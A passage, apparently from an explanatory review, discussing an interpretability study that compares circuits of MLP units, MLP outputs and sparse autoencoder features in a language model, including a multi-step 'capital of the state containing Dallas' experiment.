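where m is the preference for the right verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ means that every component has its average value. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing kept and 3.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked the reverse, that replacing only the circuit removes the preference.

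Circuits of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of MLP activations to work equally well. Every output coordinate is a weighted sum of the MLP units, so if any mixture were as good as a unit, one might expect the circuits to be similar in size. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which makes the units a privileged basis. However, the outputs are not a rotation of the activations, because each layer has 14,336 units but only 4,096 outputs. The researchers did not try a random rotation of the MLP activations, which would be the closest counterpart to the 2013 comparison.

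The result for sparse autoencoders depended on how the researchers chose the components. With a common method for estimating each component's effect, circuits made of units had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. With a newer method called RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 units, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 MLP units at each word position, gave nearly perfect results. Units also have the advantage of being exact, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction leaves an error that researchers have to treat as an extra component.

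In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers identified 257 units with a large effect on the answer, selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 questions of this kind, changing a single unit switched the answer from the capital to the state.

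The results give stronger evidence that the task depends on these units than that the units are readable. The researchers picked the 23 units for their descriptions, so we can't tell how readable the other 234 were, and they acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily. These results are compatible with Templeton's finding that random neurons are harder to describe than learned features. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can still have a specific function in one task, and a task may need few units even if most units are hard to describe.

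The advantage also belongs to units that a nonlinear function acts on. When Arora and colleagues selected components without using pairs of matching sentences, MLP activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the coordinates of the residual stream. The last hidden layer of a transformer is the final state of that stream, so the results for MLP units are not evidence that that layer's coordinates are the natural parts of the computation.
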